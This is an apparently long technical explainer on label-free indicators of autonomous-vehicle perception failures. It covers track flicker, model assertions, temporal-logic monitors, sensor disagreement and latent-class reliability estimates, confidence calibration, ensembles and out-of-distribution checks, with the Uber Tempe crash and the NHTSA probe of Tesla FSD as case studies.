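| Detector | Accuracy (higher is better) | Continuity error (lower is better) | Continuity error after smoothing |
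|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.630 | 0.862 | 0.029 |
| RetinaNet | 0.656 | 0.943 | 0.026 |
| DRN | 0.694 | 1.145 | 0.039 |
| TSSD | 0.654 | 0.762 | 0.032 |

The four most accurate detectors of the seven had the four worst continuity errors. Chen and colleagues explain that RetinaNet detects more of the difficult objects, such as small ones, but only intermittently, while SSD probably misses them. A developer who replaced SSD with RetinaNet would therefore get more accurate detection but a worse score on the continuity indicator. TSSD, a version of SSD that carries image features from one frame to the next, improved both accuracy and continuity, so the two don't have to conflict.

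These detectors are old and the clips are not driving footage, but the result is still a serious problem for using track stability as a proxy for the miss rate. Comparing track stability between two detector versions is unsafe without labels. Comparing it for one version over time, or between two streets, is more reasonable, although the mix of easy and difficult objects may differ there too.

### Rules that flag suspicious tracks

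Developers can also define what a sensible output looks like and flag any that don't fit. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) adapts this idea from programming, where an assertion checks that a condition holds while the program runs. A model assertion is a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how badly they break a rule. Each assertion in the paper took at most 60 lines of code.

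Their timing rule allows an object to change between present and absent at most once within a set period. For example, a car may drive into view but may not appear, vanish and appear again within that period. They tested this rule, and another against heavily overlapping vehicles, on traffic camera video of a street at night. On nuScenes, they tested a rule that compared lidar with camera detections. For each rule, they picked 50 flagged cases at random and checked by hand whether the detector had made an error.

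| Rule | What it flags | Real detector errors among 50 flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | An object that vanishes briefly and returns | 48 |
| Appear | An object that is present only briefly | 44 |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily | 50 |
| Agree | A lidar detection with no matching camera detection | 49 |

In the remaining flicker and appear cases, the detector was right but the software that linked its boxes made a mistake, so every flag pointed to some kind of error. Fifty cases is a small sample, so the appear rule's 44 out of 50 is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 76 to 94 percent. The camera was also fixed in place, which makes the task easier than on a moving car.

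Some of the errors were ones in which the detector had been very confident. The flagged errors included boxes around the 94th percentile of confidence, and a monitor that looked only for low confidence would have passed them. The flags were useful for repair too. Kang and colleagues retrained the detector on 1,000 frames with automatically corrected boxes, 750 of which had triggered the flicker rule. Its accuracy on the traffic video rose from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100 without any new human labels. (Developers can use the same flags to choose which recordings a car should upload.)

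These figures are predictive values, though. Kang and colleagues did not measure the rules' sensitivity, so a fleet operator can't convert the number of flags into an error rate. A real error also isn't necessarily dangerous, since a flickering detection of a parked car across the street counts as much as one of a cyclist in the lane.

The rules also need frequent frames. Kang and colleagues could not use the flicker rule on nuScenes because the dataset supplied only two frames a second, and a 0.4-second gap can fall entirely between two frames. A company that saves bandwidth by uploading two frames a second from each car would have the same problem, unless the car calculates the measure on board.

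Temporal logic is a more formal way to write such rules. It is a mathematical language for statements about order and timing, such as "whenever A happens, B must follow within two seconds". Engineers have long used it to check signals like speed and temperature. Perception is harder because each frame can contain a different number of objects. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, present a monitoring tool that uses an extended logic, in which a rule can refer to every object in a frame and compare it with the same object in another frame. They wrote two rules for camera images:

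- If the software reports an object with a confidence above 0.8 and the object is away from the edges of the image, the previous frame must contain the same object with a confidence above 0.7.
- An object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30 percent.

They ran the tool in the CARLA driving simulator, with a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road and a partly hidden pedestrian stepping out suddenly. They reported only computing time, not how many alarms came from real errors. With ten objects in view, a check took about half a millisecond, which is fast enough for a moving car but nearly 40 times as long as with five.

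Both rules would probably give false alarms in traffic. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van may be absent from one frame and clearly visible in the next, which breaks the first rule even if the detector works perfectly. The second rule can give a false alarm when the car turns. A car that turns 90 degrees in three seconds rotates 3 degrees per frame at 10 frames a second. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 20 metres away takes up 1.4 degrees of the view, so her boxes in successive frames would not overlap. Engineers can avoid this by correcting for the car's rotation first, or by applying the rule to positions on the ground.

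*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) argues that model assertions and temporal-logic monitors check one module at a time and so miss the chance to compare modules. This criticism is fair for the flicker rule and both PerceMon rules, but Kang and colleagues' rule on lidar and camera already compares modules.

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, object that a monitor can check a rule about pedestrians only after another learned module has detected them in the sensor data, and that module may be unreliable itself. They instead apply temporal logic directly to embeddings, the lists of numbers in which a neural network encodes its input. Such monitors could in principle judge a sequence of events without an object list. In simulated and physical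 tasks of the kind that robot arms perform, they report strong agreement with the true sequence across several environments. A car could benefit from a check that doesn't depend on the detector having reported the pedestrian, but handling objects on a table is a much narrower problem than driving through a city.

### What flicker could have revealed before the Tempe crash

In the Tempe crash, the software's main safeguard for people crossing away from a crosswalk depended on classifying them consistently. According to the NTSB, the software gave such pedestrians no expected destination. It could still predict from their observed speed that they would cross, but only while it continually detected them and classified them as pedestrians. It never classified the woman in this crash as a pedestrian, and it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her class.

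The log shows five separate class changes between 5.6 and 1.2 seconds before impact, plus "several" in the 1.1 seconds when the class alternated between vehicle and other. If "several" means three, the class changed eight times in 4.4 seconds, or 1.8 times per second. That rate would have exceeded almost any sensible threshold for an object in a traffic lane.

For a safety indicator, it is more useful to know whether earlier drives contained the same warning. Uber's cars had completed that 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, and the operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. If one lap in 50 included such an encounter, the fleet would have recorded 1,000 of them. If the software had repeatedly changed its classification of the person in one in ten of those encounters, engineers would have had 100 recordings to examine. Uber's logs could have shown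 whether the software had treated those people as erratically as the woman in Tempe.

The crash record gave no comparable warning. Uber's cars had been involved in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car. In two, the test car hit a bollard or a parked car, and in the other two, a passing pedestrian damaged it while it was stationary. A lagging indicator based on these events would have drawn attention to rear-end collisions.

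A flicker indicator that counted class changes within each track could have missed this case. The NTSB writes that after each change of class, the software perceived the woman as a new object. If the tracker also gave her a new identity number, the count would have been zero. The developer would have needed to link tracks by position or count new tracks that started in open view, since a new object kept appearing in the middle of a lit road exactly where another had just ended.

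Engineers would also have had to find out why the flicker mattered. It was dangerous because of how the prediction software handled a change of class, so a team that looked only at the detector might have regarded it as a minor defect. According to the NTSB, Uber changed the software after the crash to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to consider that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. Together, these changes would make the same amount of flicker much less dangerous. A threshold for class changes therefore applies only to a specific version of the detector and of the prediction software.

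### When stable tracks are misleading

An object that the detector never reports has no track to break, so it does not affect continuity. Chen and colleagues deliberately leave such objects out for this reason. Zhang and Wang's fragment error also fails to penalize them, even though it uses ground truth, because it is lowest both when the detector always finds an object and when it never does.

A detector can flicker less as it gets worse. Suppose it finds a pedestrian in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames. The chance that she goes from detected to missed, or from missed to detected, between one frame and the next is 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and falls as p drops below that.

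| Chance of detection per frame | Chance of a status change between frames |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 0% | 0% |

The fragment error is the same for a detector that finds a pedestrian in 90 percent of frames as for one that finds her in 10 percent. Label-free measures are even more misleading at low detection rates. If the tracker needs three detections in a row to start a track, a pedestrian with a 10 percent chance of detection in each frame has a one in 1,000 chance of starting one at any given frame, so she will usually leave no track. If dirt builds up on a camera, the flicker rate may therefore rise and then fall as the camera becomes useless. A falling rate indicates better perception only if the number of tracked objects on the same streets stays about the same.

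Occlusion has the opposite effect and breaks good tracks. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s behind a five-metre van is out of sight for about 3.6 seconds, or 36 frames. Most trackers will have deleted her track by the time she emerges and will start a new one. On a busy street such breaks could easily outnumber the real errors, so the indicator should cover only objects in open view. The car can check for occlusion using its own object list, but if it has failed to detect the van, it will wrongly count the break as an error, so raw lidar data provides a better check.

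The measures are also easy to improve without improving perception, a criticism Luiten and colleagues make of fragmentation counts and similar simple scores. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the smoothing software filled each gap with a predicted box, and both gap measures fell to zero for all seven detectors, although the detectors had not changed. Filling a short gap may well help the planner, but an indicator calculated afterwards no longer measures how often the detector loses an object.

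Suppressing short tracks has a more direct drawback because it delays reports of real objects. Chen and colleagues' software reported an object only after tracking it for about ten frames, which takes about a second at 10 frames a second. This removes many phantoms, which rarely last that long, but a car at 15 m/s travels 15 metres in that time. A developer under pressure to reduce flicker could raise the requirement from three frames to ten. Short tracks would disappear from the dashboard, but at the same speed the car would travel another 10.5 metres before reporting each pedestrian.

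A sounder indicator would count, per 1,000 encounters, how often the detector loses an object for more than, say, 0.3 seconds while the object is in open view, within stopping distance and in or near the car's path. The developer would calculate it from the detector's output before smoothing, and link detections by position so that deleting a track can't hide a gap. The developer would also report the distance at which the planner first receives a usable track of a pedestrian, because heavier smoothing shortens that distance. To find people the detector never reports, the developer needs another source of information, such as a second sensor.

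## Disagreement between sensors

If a car's lidar detects a pedestrian and its camera doesn't, at least one of them is probably wrong. Comparing sensors can therefore reveal people whom one detector missed completely, which track stability can't do, and it doesn't require labeled data. It fails when both sensors miss the same person, because their object lists then show no disagreement about that person.

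### Lining up two object lists

The comparison uses the objects that each sensor's detector reports before fusion. Some systems merge camera and lidar data inside one neural network and produce only a single list of objects, so their developers have to run a separate detector for each sensor just for monitoring.

The software first has to align the lists in time. Otherwise two correct detections of a fast-moving car can look like different objects. In their 2022 experiments, Antonante and colleagues paired the outputs that were closest in time. A more precise method is to shift each object by its speed multiplied by the time difference.

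The software then converts both lists to the same coordinates, using the position and angle at which each sensor is mounted. An error of one degree in the angle displaces an object 50 metres away by 0.9 metres. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) catalogues sensor faults, including vibration that shifts sensors relative to each other, calibration that drifts with temperature, and processing delays that leave a radar's target list out of date. All three can cause disagreement even if both detectors work properly. A shifted sensor is fairly easy to recognise because it displaces every object in the same direction, whereas a detection error usually affects only one.

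Next, the software discards objects outside the area that both sensors cover. Antonante and colleagues also discarded anything more than five metres from a drivable lane. They matched the remaining objects with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the set of pairs with the smallest total distance. Their tests covered the first three properties in the table, and a developer could add a test for speed.

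| Property | Sign of disagreement | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The lists contain different numbers of objects | A miss and a phantom in the same list cancel out |
| Position | Two matched objects are at least 2.5 metres apart | Radar may locate the strongest reflection instead of the object's centre |
| Class | Two matched objects have different classes | Both detectors may have learned the same mistake |
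| Speed | Two matched objects differ in speed by more than a set limit | Radar directly measures only movement towards or away from it |

If the camera misses a pedestrian and reports a phantom object ten metres away from her, both lists still contain one object, so the existence test passes. The algorithm then pairs the phantom with the pedestrian, and the position test fails. The alarm is justified, but engineers who relied on its type would look for a position error instead of a missed detection and a false one.

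Exact numerical comparison can also be unreliable. *RACF* (2026), which presents a system for correcting a car's distance measurements, found that converting lidar distances directly into camera distances gave very unstable results. The system therefore uses the lidar only to check whether the camera's distance is plausible.

### When a difference is not an error

A roof-mounted lidar may detect a child over the bonnet of a parked car that blocks the view of the bumper-mounted radar. The radar's miss is unavoidable, so the indicator should exclude such cases. Range is harder to account for because detection becomes gradually less likely with distance.

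Cao and colleagues ran one camera detector and one lidar detector on nuScenes and recorded which of them found each labelled object.

| Distance from the car | Both detect | Only one detects | Neither detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 23.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 34.1% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 34.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 22.6% | 58.3% |

The detectors disagreed slightly less often beyond 50 metres than within 10 metres, but the share of objects that both missed was 11 times as large beyond 50 metres. Anyone who had only the disagreement rates would conclude that perception was about equally good at both distances.

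The miss rates are high partly because the matching rule was strict. It required the reported and labelled boxes to overlap by at least 30 percent, so a pedestrian's box that was 70 centimetres wide counted as a miss if it was 40 centimetres out of place. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how many people a real car would miss.

The normal rate of disagreement also depends on the type of object. The share of objects that only the camera found was 16.8 percent for traffic cones and 2.9 percent for trucks. A fleet with a single threshold for all objects could cross it when roadworks fill a street with cones, even if both detectors are as good as before. The developer needs an expected rate for each type of object and distance. The rate should also account for direction, since the lidar's advantage was greater behind the car than in front.

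Cao and colleagues used these patterns to map how reliable the camera and lidar are at each location around the car, based on distance, direction and the density of lidar points. They used the map to improve fusion, but a developer could also use such a map to calculate how much disagreement to expect.

### What disagreement reveals about misses

Let a be the share of pedestrians that the camera misses and b the share that the lidar misses. If the misses are independent and there are no phantoms, then:

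disagreement rate = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

joint miss rate = ab

If the sensors independently miss a = 2 percent and b = 3 percent of pedestrians, they disagree on 4.88 percent and both miss 0.06 percent. If a shared cause, such as dense spray, also blinds both sensors for 0.5 percent of pedestrians, the joint miss rate rises to about 0.56 percent (0.5 percent plus 99.5 percent of 0.06 percent). The disagreement rate falls to 4.86 percent (99.5 percent of 4.88 percent).

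| Per 100,000 pedestrians | Independent misses | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both detect | 95,060 | 94,585 |
| Only the camera detects | 2,940 | 2,925 |
| Only the lidar detects | 1,940 | 1,930 |
| Neither detects | 60 | 560 |

Joint misses have risen ninefold, while the number of disagreements has fallen by about 24. Chance alone typically changes the number of disagreements by about 70 in a sample of this size, so the developer would not notice the rise in joint misses.

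The developer can't observe the last row but can estimate it if the misses are independent. Multiplying the two "only" rows and dividing by the first gives 2,940 × 1,940 / 95,060, or 60. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by making two catches and counting how many fish appear in both. The same calculation also gives 60 for the figures with the shared cause, although the sensors jointly missed 560 people.

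Shared causes of sensor error are common enough to matter. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) lists low sun, strong gusts of rain and objects that reflect poorly as reasons a sensor makes several errors in a row. Some of these can affect two sensors at once. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) treats the driving scenario as a common cause. Its example is a stationary object, which may be harder for several types of sensor to detect than a moving one.

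*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* estimates each sensor's detection rate separately for stationary objects. This helps with known causes of dependence between sensors, because much of that dependence may disappear when engineers compare similar objects. For rare situations, it also calls for test-track experiments, where engineers can place an object in front of the car and so know it is there. Neither step identifies shared causes that nobody has thought of.

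*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argued more optimistically that developers could validate three sensing subsystems with far less data than a complete system would need, and asserted that some pairs of sensors make completely uncorrelated errors. The nuScenes results make that assertion hard to accept for cameras and lidar. Even within 10 metres, where distance doesn't explain the misses, the two detectors jointly missed 5.2 percent of objects, compared with 2.9 percent if their misses had been independent.

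### Estimating reliability without ground truth

The fish-counting calculation ignores phantoms, which are detections of objects that don't exist. An object that only the lidar reports could be a phantom or a pedestrian whom the camera missed. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), a German paper on validating perception, describes a model that estimates both phantom and missed detections from the sensors' outputs alone.

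The model divides driving into short time steps and considers a limited area around the car. At each step, the area either contains at least one object or is empty, and nobody knows which. Each sensor either reports an object there or doesn't. Let p be the probability that the area contains an object, d a sensor's probability of detecting it, and f its probability of reporting an object in an empty area. If the errors are independent, the probability that the camera (C) and lidar (L) report an object and the radar (R) doesn't is:

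p × d_C × d_L × (1 − d_R) + (1 − p) × f_C × f_L × (1 − f_R)

The first half covers a real object that the radar missed, and the second covers a phantom that both the camera and lidar report. Three sensors can produce eight patterns of reports, each with a formula like this one. The developer counts how often each pattern occurs and looks for the values of p, d and f that best fit the counts. Berk and colleagues use Bayesian estimation, which gives a range of plausible values for each.

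| Sensors | Patterns | Frequencies the developer can use | Unknown values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 9 |

The frequencies add up to 100 percent, so there is always one fewer usable frequency than there are patterns. Two sensors give three usable frequencies, which can't determine five unknowns without outside knowledge. Three sensors give just enough frequencies if the errors are independent, but none are left to test that assumption. With four sensors, six frequencies are left over, and the developer can start to estimate how strongly the errors are linked.

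Berk, Schubert and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (2019). The method recovered the correct error rates when the model adequately described the links between sensor errors. They say the main difficulty is checking that model without ground truth.

Results on real data are mixed. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) compared the method's estimates with labelled data from five sensors and found the estimates to be of the right order of magnitude. In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) obtained close estimates on the Waymo dataset, but the results were not robust to changes in the method's parameters. This is a serious weakness after deployment, when a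 developer would have no labels for checking which parameters were right.

Correlated errors are dangerous because they make the estimated miss rates too low. Suppose the car records a million time steps and 100,000 of them contain a pedestrian. If a shared cause blinds every sensor in 500 of those steps, they look the same in the record as the some 900,000 steps that really were empty, and a model that assumes independence will count them as empty too. It will put the camera's miss rate at 2 percent when the true figure is 2.5 percent, and it will underestimate the joint miss rate by a much larger factor. Statisticians call this type of model a latent class model, and it is also used for medical tests and jury verdicts. Spencer (2008) examines this bias in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers*.

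A third sensor can expose a shared cause that affects only the other two. Suppose a radar detects 90 percent of pedestrians, including those in the spray that blinds the camera and lidar. Of the 560 people whom the other two miss, the radar will report about 504. Without the shared cause, it would report 54 such people. But many reports from the radar alone could also mean that it produces many phantoms, so engineers need to label a sample of these reports.

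Even weak correlation between sensors' errors greatly reduces the benefit of redundancy. Berk and colleagues (2018) considered a car that accepts an object only if two of its three sensors report it, with a target of one critical error per billion hours. If errors are independent, each sensor may make about 1.5 errors per 1,000 hours, a rate that developers could check with roughly 1,000 hours of testing. If errors have a correlation of 0.01, meaning roughly that when one sensor makes an error, a given other sensor has a one percent chance of making it too, the permitted rate falls to about 3.4 errors per 100 million hours, which is more than 40,000 times stricter.

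### Working out which sensor is wrong

A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests that software predict the current scene from earlier ones and the car's own movement, and that engineers suspect the sensor whose data differ more from the prediction. This should work when a camera suddenly becomes blurred, but it could give the wrong answer when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, because the data from the sensor that correctly detects her will differ more from the prediction.

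With a third sensor, the developer can look for the one that disagrees with the other two. Identifying up to t faulty units with certainty requires at least 2t + 1 units in total, a rule that Antonante and colleagues (2020) took from research on multiprocessor computers. One fault therefore requires three units, and two faults require five. The units must also check one another in enough combinations.

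Their 2022 paper turned this idea into a diagnostic graph, which links each consistency test to the faults that could make it fail. If the camera's list disagrees with both the lidar's and the radar's, and those two agree with each other, a single camera fault is the simplest explanation. Antonante and colleagues tried three ways of finding the faults:

- An optimisation program looked for the smallest set of faults that would explain every failed test.
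- A probabilistic model, called a factor graph, looked for the most likely set. It used labelled examples to learn how often each test misses a fault or raises a false alarm.
- Neural networks learned to predict the faults directly from the test results.

They applied these methods to Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator that supplied the ground truth. Apollo produced object lists from a camera, a lidar, a radar and their fusion. Every 0.3 seconds, 18 tests compared each pair of lists for the existence, position and class of objects. The ten scenarios included an overturned truck, a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck and two turkeys on the road.

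Antonante and colleagues also included two simple rules for comparison. One labeled everything that a failed test covered as faulty. The other labeled only the source that came lower in a fixed ranking, with radar at the top and the camera at the bottom.

| Method | Correct about individual faults | Correct about whether there was any fault |
|---|---|---|
| Blame everything | 84.9% | 89.1% |
| Blame the lower-ranked source | 92.4% | 89.1% |
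| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Best neural network for individual faults | 92.8% | 76.7% |

The factor graph was the most accurate at identifying individual faults, but it beat the fixed ranking by only 0.9 percentage points on 165 test samples. Accuracy also makes fault detection look better than it is, because it counts every healthy component that a method correctly leaves unflagged. About 85 percent of the faults that the factor graph flagged were real, and it found 67 percent of those present.

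The last column matters more for a safety indicator, which often needs to show only that something went wrong. The simple rules did better on this measure because they raised an alarm whenever any test failed, whereas the factor graph sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. A developer could therefore base the indicator on failed tests and use the factor graph to decide which component to examine first.

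Another scenario shows both the method's value and its main weakness. A deer crosses the road, and only the radar detects it. In ten runs at different times of day and in different weather, the disagreement between radar and camera raised an alarm an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision. The car needed about one second to stop. In the run that Antonante and colleagues describe in detail, the deer then left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. For a few metres, the camera and lidar both missed it and the alarm stopped, although the car was still heading for the deer.

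Majority voting would have made things worse. A car that required two of three sensors to confirm an object would have ignored the deer throughout, because only the radar detected it.

### Comparing sensors during ordinary driving

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that compares several perception models on a moving vehicle. When one model's output differs from the others' by more than a limit taken from the hazard analysis, the monitor excludes that model from fusion and saves the raw sensor data along with the conflicting outputs. If the vehicle can't resolve the problem itself, the monitor alerts a person in a remote control centre. In one test, the camera model classified a poster as a truck, but the lidar model did not.

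Ignoring the sensor that disagrees with the others is sensible in the poster example but would be dangerous in the deer example. A more cautious design would slow the car until a closer view resolves the disagreement, though the car would sometimes brake unnecessarily.

Saving data only when models disagree makes the volume manageable. The sensors in a research project that Aslam and colleagues cite produce about 33 gigabytes per kilometre. A thousand cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day would produce 6.7 petabytes daily, far too much to upload. But this filter discards the recordings in which every model missed the same pedestrian. A developer who retrains the detectors on the saved data will therefore correct only errors that at least one sensor caught. The developer again needs a random sample of unflagged driving to find the errors that all the sensors share.

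Aslam and colleagues' design also has a backup perception system that uses no machine learning. It groups lidar points into clusters and compares their shapes with simple geometric ones, such as a rectangle for a vehicle and a cylinder for a pedestrian. They intend it to take over when the learned models encounter something unfamiliar, but its output could also be usefully compared with that of the learned models. It has no training data, so it can't share their training gaps and might detect a fallen sofa that they all miss. It still depends on the lidar, so it will also miss an object that returns no laser points.

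### Cars with only one type of sensor

Some manufacturers, including Tesla, rely on cameras alone. They can still compare two cameras that cover the same area, which can reveal dirt on one lens or an object blocking one view. They can also compare two neural networks that analyse the same image, to find mistakes that only one of them has learned. Neither comparison helps much in fog or darkness, when the images may contain too little information for any detector.

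*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) tested how independent redundant perception networks are. Their errors were correlated, and combining the networks worked far less well than it would have with independent errors. The paper also points out that proving a low correlation itself takes a lot of data, so redundancy saves less testing than it is supposed to.

The disagreement rate can look better when detectors tend to miss the same objects. Suppose each of two detectors misses 2 percent of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, the detectors disagree on 3.92 percent of pedestrians and both miss 0.04 percent. If each detector misses half of the pedestrians the other misses, they disagree on 2 percent and both miss 1 percent, 25 times as many as in the independent case.

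Sensors of different types aren't necessarily independent either. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) distinguishes sensors that are only redundant from sensing subsystems that are redundant and independent. If the software needs the camera, radar and lidar together to build an accurate picture of the road, it probably can't build one when any of them fails. Independent subsystems can each build a usable picture alone. The difference also affects monitoring. For example, if the camera detector searches only where the radar has already detected something, it will rarely contradict the radar, so their agreement is little evidence that either is correct.

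A manufacturer with camera-only cars could fit lidar to a few of them and drive these on the same roads as the rest of the fleet. The lidar would reveal some of the objects that all the cameras miss, and engineers could use the result to estimate how many such misses occur for each disagreement in the other cars. They would have to repeat the measurement after a major software update, because retraining can change which errors the detectors share.

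## When the perception system reports on itself

Developers can log signs of poor perception even in a car that relies on cameras alone and has no lidar or radar to check them against. They can do the same in cars with several types of sensor. None of the signals in the table needs labels.

| Signal | What goes in | What comes out | Possible fleet-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | One candidate object | A score from 0 to 1 | Pedestrians whose score passes the cutoff too late, per 1,000 encounters |
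| Uncertainty | One image, analysed by several networks | How far their answers differ | Encounters with a large difference, per 1,000 |
| Unfamiliarity | The network's internal description of an image | Distance from the training data | Flagged clips per 1,000 km |
| Camera degradation | Raw images and exposure settings | Clear or degraded | Degraded minutes per 1,000 hours |

### Confidence, and why its average misleads

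A detector gives each candidate object a raw score z and usually converts it to a confidence with a formula such as 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A raw score of 2 becomes 0.88. The software then drops every candidate whose confidence is below a cutoff.

A detector is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90 percent of the boxes with a confidence of 0.9 contain the reported object. Engineers check this on labelled recordings by grouping boxes with similar confidence and counting the correct ones. If the detector is overconfident, they can divide its raw scores by a constant before converting them to confidences, a correction known as temperature scaling. A constant of 2 lowers a confidence of 0.88 to 0.73. But the constant comes from recordings labelled before release, so it may not suit conditions missing from them.

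If calibration holds, one minus the average confidence estimates the share of detections that are false, which makes average confidence a tempting indicator. In the invented example below, the detector is perfectly calibrated in clear daylight and is then used in low sun, with the same 950 pedestrians present in both cases.

| | Clear daylight | Low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes with confidence 0.95 | 800 (760 correct) | 700 (560 correct) |
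| Boxes with confidence 0.70 | 200 (140 correct) | 300 (150 correct) |
| Average confidence | 0.90 | 0.875 |
| Estimated share of false detections | 10% | 12.5% |
| Actual share of false detections | 10% | 29% |
| Pedestrians missed | 50 | 240 |

The estimate rises by 2.5 percentage points, while the real figure nearly triples. Misses increase almost fivefold, but the average confidence score doesn't include them because a missed pedestrian has no bounding box and therefore no score.

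Average confidence can rise as perception gets worse. If the glare had erased only the 200 less confident boxes, the average would have risen from 0.90 to 0.95, although 140 real pedestrians would have disappeared from the object list. Similarly, the detector that Alam and colleagues audited produced correct boxes but missed many objects.

Labelling a few hundred boxes from each main condition would reveal the miscalibration. Of 200 low-sun boxes with a confidence of 0.95, engineers would expect 190 to be correct but would find about 160.

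### Uncertainty from several networks

A single confidence score doesn't distinguish an ambiguous image from a gap in training. To tell them apart, engineers can train an ensemble, which is several copies of a network started from different random points, and run every copy on the same image. A method that needs less computation runs one network several times with random parts switched off.

Suppose four networks each estimate the probability that a shape is a pedestrian. In one image all four give 0.5. In another, two give 0.95 and two give 0.05. The average is 0.5 both times, but the networks disagree only about the second image. A common measure of this disagreement is:

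disagreement = H(average probability) − average of H(each probability)

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero as the probability nears 0 or 1. The disagreement is zero for the first image and 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits for the second. The first result is typical of fog, where the image may hold too little information for any network. The second suggests that the training data did not settle the answer, and more examples of that kind could help.

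Engineers can calculate disagreement for every patch of an image as well as for every reported box, so it can flag a pedestrian missing from the final object list if at least one network responded to her. Four networks need about four times as much computing as one, so a developer may prefer to run the ensemble offline on a sample of recordings and report the share of encounters in which disagreement exceeds a limit. Disagreement won't reveal an error that all the networks share.

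### Checks for unfamiliar images

Researchers call a check for unfamiliar inputs *out-of-distribution detection*. Many versions use the network's features, the list of numbers into which it condenses an image before it decides what the image contains. Engineers record the features of the training images and then measure how far each new image lies from them. One standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

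d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new image's list of features, μ is the training average, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations between the image and the average. An image counts as unfamiliar if d is above a chosen limit.

Researchers often grade such checks by their false alarm rate at the setting that catches 95 percent of unfamiliar images. With a rate of 5 percent, most flags would be false on the road, where unfamiliar images are rare, even though that rate may look respectable on a benchmark where they are plentiful. If one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a million frames contain 100 unfamiliar ones. The check would flag 95 of them, along with about 50,000 familiar frames, so only about one flag in 500 would be correct. At 10 frames a second, the car would raise a false alarm every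 two seconds on average. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be around one in 10,000.

A developer can reduce flags by requiring several in a row, but a familiar scene that triggers one false alarm will often trigger the next. It is more practical to count flagged clips than frames, and to compare the count with earlier months on the same streets.

Even a check that detected unfamiliar inputs perfectly would not reliably detect errors. A detector may easily find a van with a strange paint job, even if the van is unlike anything in the training data. It can also miss a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, though this is a familiar sight. The check's flags are therefore better for choosing recordings for people to label than for estimating a miss rate.

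### Detectors of blocked and dazzled cameras

Some causes of poor perception are visible in the raw image. Direct sun saturates many pixels, fog lowers contrast, and dirt on the lens stays in the same part of the picture while the scene moves. Software can measure these effects directly, or a network can learn to detect them from labelled examples. The result is usually a severity score. When the score passes a threshold, the car cleans the lens, slows down, warns the driver or hands over control.

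The obvious fleet-level indicator is the share of time that the system reports its cameras as degraded. That share could fall because the weather is clearer or because the detector has stopped recognising fog. A developer can distinguish the two using information that doesn't come from the camera. The developer can calculate the sun's position relative to the car from the time, the place and the car's heading, and weather stations record fog. If 500 cars drive directly towards a low sun on a clear evening and only three log any glare, engineers should check the detector.

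For a system with a human driver, the warning time matters more than the number of warnings. At 30 m/s (67 mph), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking and another 66 metres while stopping on dry asphalt. The warning must come at least 3.7 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. With only one second's warning, the driver would hit the obstacle before beginning to brake, but the warning would still appear in the log as a successful detection. A useful indicator would be the share of degraded episodes in which the driver had at least four seconds' notice.

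### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detector

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that relies entirely on cameras and requires driver supervision. Tesla began moving away from combining cameras with radar in mid-2021. As part of that change, it developed a system to detect degraded visibility and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash to the US road safety regulator on 27 June 2024, under a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes. Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detector the next day.

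NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 to assess whether FSD could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) listed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of them fatal, and covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles.

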